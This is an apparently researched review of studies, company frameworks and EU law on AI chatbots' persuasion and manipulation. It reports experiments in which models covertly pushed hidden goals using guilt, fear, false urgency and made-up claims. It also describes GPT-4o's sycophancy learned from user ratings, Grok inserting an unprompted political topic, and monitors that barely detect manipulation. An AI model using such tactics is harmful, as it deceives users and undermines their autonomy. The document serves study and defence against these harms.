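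When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But the accuracy of the 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it followed the instruction to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

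The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and start using less reliable ones.

A developer might be able to avoid some of the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. A company that rewards only persuasion has no reason to look for such methods, because the false claims do it no harm.

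Accuracy also isn't enough to make an argument fair. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the study, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could list twenty true facts in favour of a policy and pass a fact-check, even if it left out the one fact that would change the listener's mind.

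### Conversations before real elections

For a paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of television-style advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, although Science in Poland reports 2.3.

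The effects were larger in other experiments. Chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points in 2025, and a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. Perhaps Americans had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

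Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Two campaigns could therefore use the same chatbot with the same instructions and mislead voters to different degrees.

These experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not votes. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This did not make them immune, but they could see the attempt and argue back. On the hidden-influence account, much of the AI's influence, apart from its false claims, was therefore persuasion rather than manipulation.

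### Debating champions and charity canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested leading models from several companies against people who are good at changing minds. In every human group except the ordinary people, the best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with AI's.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
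|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Their choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
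| Most of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have done better mainly because it was faster. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote almost 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached ones and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

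This is partly reassuring, because nothing in it suggests that AI persuades through a secret psychological technique. But the participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. They were about equally likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether few or many of the claims in the conversation were false, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

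The format suited the AI because the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. A patient's longtime doctor or a canvasser speaking face to face might do much better.

In the last experiment, 18 canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a control group, and Claude increased it by about 21p. The result shows that AI can affect behaviour, but it provides little evidence about large decisions, because a small sum that someone has just received is easier to give away than money they need for rent.

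Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a new donation test about four and a half months after the first, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

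All these results depend on people agreeing to have the conversation. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues did not, because its chatbot argued covertly with some users about universal basic income. Its instructions allowed it to raise the subject only once per conversation, and only where it came up naturally. A different group had the open conversation at the end.

The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation shifted it by 0.49, roughly ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of the questions as an imaginary ballot, in which the hidden arguments changed 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and even the more precise opinion scale only just suggests that the hidden arguments had an effect.

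The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no easier to persuade. The hidden arguments were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

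This weakens the fear that a company could quietly rewrite a chatbot's instructions and change what millions of people think. A company that wants a larger effect has to make the chatbot raise the subject more often, and then people notice. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatment.

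But the experiment doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it ineffective, because the hidden arguments were also much shorter and less frequent. A smaller test in the same project better separated the effect of hiding an argument from the effects of its length and frequency. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had secretly told to be positive about the subject with some participants and balanced with others. The positive version shifted opinion about five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Hidden influence can evidently work when the user has already chosen the subject.

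That matters for people who ask a chatbot how to vote, though such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, while almost 6% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

The timing of the surveys also favoured the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later. If the effect faded as quickly as those of the conversations with debaters and AI, the gap between 1% and 21% could shrink considerably within a year.

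A determined company could also train a model to persuade or feed it biased sources, rather than just add a cautious instruction as these researchers did. But the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views about it, so the same method would probably shift opinions less on abortion or immigration.

Velez and colleagues argue that losing customers would discourage companies from using chatbots to deliver hidden arguments. Users who received the hidden arguments found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. Outside audits seem a better safeguard, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a change in its answers.

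Susser and colleagues could accept all these numbers and still object, because they think it is wrong to steer people secretly even if it hardly works. The numbers matter more to Klenk and Hancock, who want evidence before anyone claims that manipulation has reduced people's autonomy. Here it seems to have reduced most users' autonomy very little.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

A chatbot might also influence people without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in thousands of simulated conversations with five models. They took requests for advice or information from four Reddit forums and had language models play the users.

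Almost every reply from the models contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. But the list of techniques is broad. It includes encouragement and compliments, and the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the models' replies. By this standard, a maths teacher's ordinary explanations would count as persuasion. The simulated users had no beliefs to change, so the study can't show whether the techniques worked.

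Its comparisons are more useful than its totals. More than half of the replies about mental health offered encouragement, compared with a fifth of all replies. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much affirmation could confirm harmful beliefs, as GPT-4o's flattery did. When told to be persuasive, the models more often framed information to favour one side, and the share of replies inviting the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. An auditor looking for hidden persuasion could check for a similar drop.

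There is some evidence that a chatbot's ordinary answers can change opinions. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) cites an experiment by Potter and co-authors in which likely voters changed their views after talking to a model that had no instructions to persuade them. A company therefore can't assume that its chatbot is neutral just because it has no instructions to take sides.

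### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

The same abilities can help people abandon false beliefs. In 2024 Costello and co-authors had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to each person. Dönmez and Falenska report that belief in the theories fell by 20%. Costello's team followed participants for two months and called the change durable.

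Later experiments support this result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This effect was somewhat larger than that of their own open conversation about basic income. In one study that Waldron describes, the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines.

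Trust still matters to some extent. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Corrections may therefore work worst for people who already suspect that the chatbot is biased against their political side.

Outside experiments, a chatbot can correct a conspiracy believer only if that person is willing to discuss the belief with a chatbot that disagrees. This may happen more often than expected, because users of the social network X now ask Grok to check claims during public arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites several studies of this habit, including one of the 2025 Portuguese elections. It also cites an experiment in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge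 as much as searching the internet did. But Grok has also brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, so people who rely on it for corrections depend on whoever writes its instructions.

A health agency might use the method to answer questions about vaccines. In a 2023 study that Dönmez and Falenska cite, people often found pro-vaccination messages written by AI more persuasive than those written by humans, except when the AI messages were labelled as such. In a later experiment, such labels did not make messages on policy less persuasive. If that also holds for health advice, an agency could disclose its use of AI without making its messages much less persuasive. False claims are a greater risk, because if a chatbot makes 37 claims in one conversation, a single false one could be enough to confirm a sceptic's suspicions.

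### Does it matter that the belief is true?

Persuasion can use a bad method even when it leads people to the truth, as when somebody frightens a friend into accepting a correct diagnosis. The method here also works for falsehoods. Costello and several of the same colleagues later showed that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

On the hidden-influence account, the ethics of persuasion depend on whether the person can see what the chatbot is doing. Someone who agrees to discuss a conspiracy theory and reads the evidence against it has been given reasons and is free to reject them. It would be harder to defend a chatbot that slipped the same arguments into a conversation about dinner, even if everything it said was true.

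Klenk's indifference account is stricter. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to defend the consensus among economists and not to invent evidence, but also to choose its arguments, tone and style "to maximize persuasiveness". On Klenk's account, this makes ChatGPT like Gorin's politician, who gives sound arguments only because they win. ChatGPT also had to identify the consensus itself, and if it got that wrong, it would have argued just as hard for the mistaken view.

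How much this matters depends on why large numbers of claims persuade people. Each claim may add some weight to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that answers a particular person's doubt. In both cases people are responding to reasons. But they may also assume that a position with so many facts behind it must be right, and then the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut. The experiments don't yet distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could add true but irrelevant facts to an argument, and if that made it more persuasive, it would be good evidence for the shortcut.

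People who think persuasion by evidence doesn't threaten autonomy can fairly reply that everyone relies on shortcuts. Most patients can't check a doctor's claims about vaccines, yet few people would say the doctor has violated their autonomy. But patients have some reason to trust a doctor, who has trained to get such things right and will sometimes tell them their worries are justified. A chatbot that corrects beliefs should meet a similar standard, giving up a claim when the user shows it is wrong and acknowledging any part of a supposed conspiracy that really happened. Training a chatbot only to reduce belief in conspiracies would not reward either behavior.

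### Who worries about what

Scholars of democracy worry most about who controls the models. Vargiu and Nai want companies to disclose what they train their models to achieve and to tell users when they are talking to AI, and they expect campaign law will need to limit political outreach by chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds that giving every campaign the same model would not remove the problem, because the company supplying the model could still decide which positions it argues for. Velez and colleagues are less worried about changes in public opinion as a whole, though they accept that even a small effect could decide a close election.

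Campaigns and charities have an obvious reason to want software that raises more money than canvassers paid £140 an hour. Some political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a large one, but it could also replace the people who now do this work. Campaigns also have to worry about chatbots they don't control, and Velez and colleagues point to politicians' efforts to change what chatbots say about them.

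Vargiu and Nai also see something hopeful in the results. The chatbots were most persuasive when they were polite and offered evidence, which suggests that voters still care about both. This counts against the view that politics is only about group loyalty and slogans, though less strongly because the voters could not tell which of the chatbots' claims were true.

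## AI companies' own rules and tests for manipulation

Several AI companies now address manipulation in their safety frameworks, which name the severe harms a company checks for when it releases a model, and in documents that describe how the model should behave. These rules mostly cover misuse by outsiders and the model's own replies. They place few limits on the employees who decide what a model is rewarded for or how an app persuades people to come back.

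### OpenAI drops persuasion, then lists manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. It dropped the category in April 2025. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories or its less developed "research categories". OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

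Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory question instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the decision to stop tracking persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", because that tracking had been a strength of the first version that other companies' frameworks lacked.

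OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, is a limited substitute for tests of manipulation. In the October 2025 edition, the company admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A rule telling ChatGPT not to manipulate people's political views also doesn't show how well ChatGPT could manipulate them if somebody got around the rule.

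OpenAI brought manipulation back into its policies in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy that explains how it meets new laws. The framework includes "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI describes as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", giving influence operations and election interference as examples. The older policy remains in force. In August 2026 OpenAI applied it to the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

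European rules probably explain why OpenAI's new framework covers manipulation again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce four large-scale risks from their most capable models: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework covers the same four risks and serves as the company's public summary for the code.

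Manipulation gets the least detailed treatment of the four risks. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no danger levels for it. It argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, because one request for a political post looks ordinary until it is connected with hundreds of others. But the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed that researchers can measure how persuasive a model is before its release, so OpenAI could test beforehand as well as monitor afterward.

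### Google's threshold and Anthropic's disclosure test

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published in April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow.

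If a model reached that level, Google would have to make a written case that releasing it was safe, and an internal body would have to accept the remaining risk. Google recommends the same security against theft for such a model as for one that could help build biological weapons. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Like OpenAI, Google calls its approach exploratory.

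Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google set these for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation, so a model that caused moderate harm by misleading many people could stay below the only manipulation threshold. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, Google may also consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The added harm may be small in that case, but if every company reasoned this way, the company with the weakest safeguards would set the standard for the rest.

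xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and hacking, among the dangerous abilities the company assesses.

In its constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people in ways Claude would not be comfortable disclosing. This rule applies to a single reply as well as to an election campaign, so it covers much more everyday influence than the thresholds do. It resembles the hidden-influence account and would rule out the savings app's secretly timed message to an anxious customer.

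The disclosure test has the same gap as that account, because it does not catch a chatbot that openly pleads with a user to stay. It also depends on the model identifying its own influence. A model that learned to flatter from user ratings might describe its praise as sincere encouragement and so disclose nothing. The constitution states an aim, so outsiders can check for this only by examining Claude's behaviour.

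### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Google's tests are based on an earlier paper written mostly by its own researchers, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes outcome harm, which results from persuasion, such as illness or lost money, from process harm, which is done by the way the persuasion works.

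| Kind of influence | Process harm | Outcome harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion**, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | No | Possible |
| **Manipulation**, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's decision-making | Yes, to autonomy or clear thinking | Possible |

For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. The outcome is terrible, but the chatbot did not manipulate anyone. Conversely, the anxious bank customer may end up richer even though the app exploited her worry.

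Daniel Susser, who helped develop the hidden-influence account, co-wrote the paper, but its definition of manipulative output doesn't require the influence to be hidden. The definition also depends on the output's likely effects, not on anyone's intentions, so it can cover both the father's open guilt-tripping and a chatbot that has no intentions.

El-Sayed and colleagues want companies to pay more attention to process, meaning how AI systems persuade people. Company policies already forbid many harmful results, such as encouraging self-harm, but results are hard to predict because they depend on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The process is easier to examine, and stopping manipulation should also prevent some harmful results, because people make worse choices when somebody exploits their biases. Attention to process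 matters even more in long conversations, where a chatbot can adjust its tactics to each answer and work in steps too small to notice.

El-Sayed and colleagues' remaining argument is that people agree more that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful. This is less convincing, because they note that many people seek out persuasive techniques to lose weight or learn a skill, and some of those people may welcome a little manipulation. They also concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames a client about their body in the same session.

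The paper also sorts the features that make a chatbot persuasive by how risky they are. Personalisation does little harm in itself, because a good adviser should fit reasons to the listener. Building rapport is riskier, since a system that seems to share someone's feelings may give the false impression that it has feelings. That objection would apply to much of what companion chatbots do, including the warm farewell that De Freitas and his co-authors used as their control.

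### Testing Gemini on 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that measured process and outcome separately. The experiment tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each person made a decision about one of three topics and then had the chance to act on it.

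| Topic | Decision | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | Whether to support a national policy, such as reforming India's farm subsidies | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus to a campaigning non-profit |
| **Finance** | How to divide an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to talk to a financial adviser | Invest some of a bonus |
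| **Health** | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Ask to talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and non-profits, and told participants so afterwards.

About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal without specifying tactics and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

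To measure outcomes, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. They counted how many people became surer of a view that matched the goal, how many crossed the midpoint to the other side, and how many took each action. To measure the process, they had a language model check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an outside group
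- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers had checked this automated judge against human ratings of policy conversations, so they used it only on that topic. At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. The lower figure matters more for ordinary products, because a business might give a chatbot a sales goal without mentioning tactics.

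Using more cues did not reliably increase the effect. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other, even though one used cues more than three times as often. Neither version significantly affected donations.

On finance, both versions of Gemini again beat the cards at reversing people's views and getting them to invest their bonus. The instructions to manipulate made Gemini better only at strengthening views people already leaned towards. On health, the instructions helped Gemini reverse people's preferences, but neither version significantly changed what people did. Without the instructions, Gemini was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Participants found it repetitive on health, and Akbulut and colleagues think its built-in safeguards might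 be the reason.

Appeals to fear or guilt seem to have backfired. People whose conversations contained them were less likely to move towards Gemini's position. People were more likely to move towards it if the conversation disparaged an outside group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since Gemini may have used appeals to fear on people who were already resisting.

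The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to sign up or spend money, though fewer became surer of their views. A company that tests only Americans could therefore miss effects on many of its users.

The comparison with cards can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. Conversation can persuade people better than text, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, even without manipulation. A third version of Gemini that argued openly and honestly for the same side would have helped to separate the effect of manipulation from that of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include honest persuasion.

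The study also covered single conversations with small stakes, and left out mental health, companionship and romance. Most of the lawsuits and new laws about chatbots concern those uses, so a good result in this study would be weak evidence about companion apps.

These findings partly support OpenAI's doubts about testing before release, since a result from one topic or country may not hold in another. They also make it more important to decide whether to judge manipulation by its process or its outcome. The EU code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so a company could respond to a high rate of manipulative cues by showing that the cues did not work. People who think manipulation wrongs its targets even when it fails would not accept that defence.

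### Automated tests

Recruiting ten thousand people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so researchers have built automated tests. DarkBench, an early one from 2025, gives a model single prompts and checks the replies for dark patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. It found dark patterns in about half of conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues list newer benchmarks that use longer exchanges. DeceptionBench examines models' written reasoning for signs of deception in health care, economic and social settings. OpenDeception simulates conversations between AI agents. PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses to persuade someone unethically, and whether outside pressure changes its answer.

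These tests can find suspicious text with little effort, but they have no human participants, so they can't show whether the text changes anyone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* shows how much this matters. Its 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice about subjects such as money, work and loneliness. In most of the conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive. Some incentives were harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, and others were beneficial.

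The researchers then scored every conversation with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, including one from work on film dialogue and another from work on courtroom transcripts. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, tracked how far people's beliefs had moved, and its correlation with the change was just 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. These methods may still be good at spotting manipulative language, but a company can't use them to tell which conversations changed someone's mind.

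Next, the researchers asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, which is much better. Telling the models the person's age, background and personality made little consistent difference.

Even so, the predictions were not very useful. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by about 14 points out of 100 on average. People's beliefs had moved by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other, so guessing that nobody would change their mind would have been almost as accurate. All four models are now old, and current ones may predict better. If they do, companies will have an easy way to find harmful conversations, but also to choose the most persuasive reply.

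### Showing people the tactics

Another approach is to warn users during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that names a chatbot's tactics as it uses them. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful goal, such as riskier investments.

About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each suspect reply had a small tag under it with the kind of pressure used. Participants could click on the reply to see the phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

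The warnings reduced how far people moved towards the chatbot's goal by 78%, from an average of 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. They also made people think the chatbot was less ethical and reliable, but reduced their intention to follow its advice by less. Most users didn't confront the chatbot. About 40% of the messages from people who had the warnings showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

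This result is much more encouraging than that of the book experiment, in which a "Sponsored" label had no significant effect. A likely reason is that these warnings told people how and why the chatbot was steering them, which Susser and colleagues had said a useful notice must do. But the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

Smith and colleagues also did not test the warnings with an honest chatbot. If a warning makes people ignore any adviser, honest or not, some of the 78% may reflect general distrust, and a false alarm could make someone reject good advice.

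The greatest obstacle to using the interface is that it relied on reading the tactic the chatbot chose before writing each reply. An independent browser extension would have only the text. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier barely agreed with them.

The company running a chatbot knows the chatbot's instructions and could give better warnings, but a company with a harmful hidden goal would be the least likely to give them. If the chatbot had learned its tactics in training, there might be no written plan to read.

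### Do the rules bind product and growth teams?

A company can manipulate its users without any outsider misusing its model. A product team might reward the model for longer conversations, or a growth team might test twenty notifications and keep the one that brings back the most people. The companies' safety frameworks hardly address such decisions. Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's abilities to cause harm, and that term would not normally describe its own marketing department. OpenAI's examples are coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public. Its framework also covers only severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. Many small harms to separate users would not fit that example.

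Rules for a model's behaviour apply to its replies whoever the user is, but much of a chatbot product lies outside those replies. An app could therefore be manipulative even if its model followed every rule. For example, the large "keep chatting" button on ChatGPT's break reminder was a design choice, and a system separate from the model picks ChatGPT's ads.

Training rewards can lead a model to break a written rule, even one that covers its replies. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

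Some promises do limit commercial decisions. After that episode, OpenAI said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if user ratings looked good, and it later promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it. Anthropic's decision to keep ads out of Claude removes one motive for prolonging conversations. These promises restrict product teams far more directly than a threshold for election interference does, but each company can revise its promises, and outsiders can't see whether teams' internal targets are consistent with them.

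Companies could extend their existing tests to these teams. Before releasing a version that keeps people talking longer, a team could compare its replies, notifications and buttons with the old version's and report any rise in appeals to guilt or false urgency. The tests would be imperfect, but a team could run them in an afternoon, and someone would at least have to explain where the extra engagement came from.

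Tests for manipulation would achieve little unless someone had the power to act on a bad result. The AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had no such authority over product teams. A member of the research group GovAI makes a similar criticism of Google in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google says it has assigned responsibilities and set procedures for escalating concerns, but does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

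## The EU's ban on manipulative AI and its proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Companies cannot change this ban as they can their own policies on manipulation. Violations carry very large fines, but the ban applies only to manipulation that causes significant harm or is likely to.

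On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act, which would also cover manipulation with smaller effects. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to take positions on the proposal before it can become law.

### What Article 5 prohibits

To establish manipulation under Article 5, an authority has to show four things:

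- **A prohibited technique.** The AI system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- **An impaired decision.** The technique appreciably weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- **Distorted behaviour.** The person therefore decides something they would not otherwise have decided. This can be the system's objective or merely its effect.
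- **Significant harm.** The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can use "purposefully" manipulative techniques even if nobody planned them, for example because it picked them up from its training data or because manipulative answers got better ratings. GPT-4o seems to have learned to flatter in much this way. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the EU's courts could read "purposefully" more narrowly, to require intent, as the word seems to suggest. That reading would excuse a chatbot that had learned to plead by itself.

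The act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so the influence doesn't have to be hidden. Open guilt-tripping could count, at least if the target can't resist it. On this point the law is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition.

Article 5 is much narrower on harm. Under the guidelines, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is lawful because it is unlikely to do significant harm. Susser and colleagues would still object to it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 prohibits a harmful process only when a harmful outcome is also likely.

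The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and put them at risk of suicidal behaviour. Ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation under the act.

A separate rule protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. An authority has to show that the system exploits the vulnerability and materially distorts the person's behaviour, and that significant harm results or is reasonably likely, but it doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique. The rule doesn't list loneliness, so a lonely adult with no disability would usually have to rely on the general rule.

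A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have had the power to impose these fines since August 2025, but several countries were late in appointing them, and no fine for manipulation under Article 5 is widely known. Italy fined the maker of Replika under data protection law. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that existing digital rules have failed to stop the harm because enforcing them is too complicated and slow. Article 5, for example, is hard to enforce because an authority has to prove that someone would have decided differently without the AI, and then connect the decision they made to serious harm.

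### Recommendation feeds and the TikTok case

Much of the AI that shapes people's behaviour isn't conversational. A recommendation feed, for example, is a stream of posts or videos that a machine-learning system picks for each user. A typical system estimates how likely the user is to finish, like or share each candidate video, combines these estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring videos. It then uses the user's reactions to improve its next estimates. Someone who slows down at videos about crash diets may get more of them without asking for them.

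Other features keep people using the feed. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where people might have stopped. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer chooses it, and push notifications bring people back after they leave. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Addictive Algorithms and the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) describes a teenager who has checked three such apps before getting out of bed.

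In February 2026 the Commission told TikTok, in preliminary findings, that its addictive design appeared to break the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay and persistent push notifications among the features at issue. The Commission also objected that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. In the same month the Commission opened a case against the online shop Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for using the app.

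In *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, Spain's data protection and competition authorities (AEPD and CNMC) say the real concern with engaging design is "when engagement becomes the objective". This is close to Klenk's indifference account. It also gives regulators something much better to look for than hours spent on an app, because a company has to write down what its system optimises.

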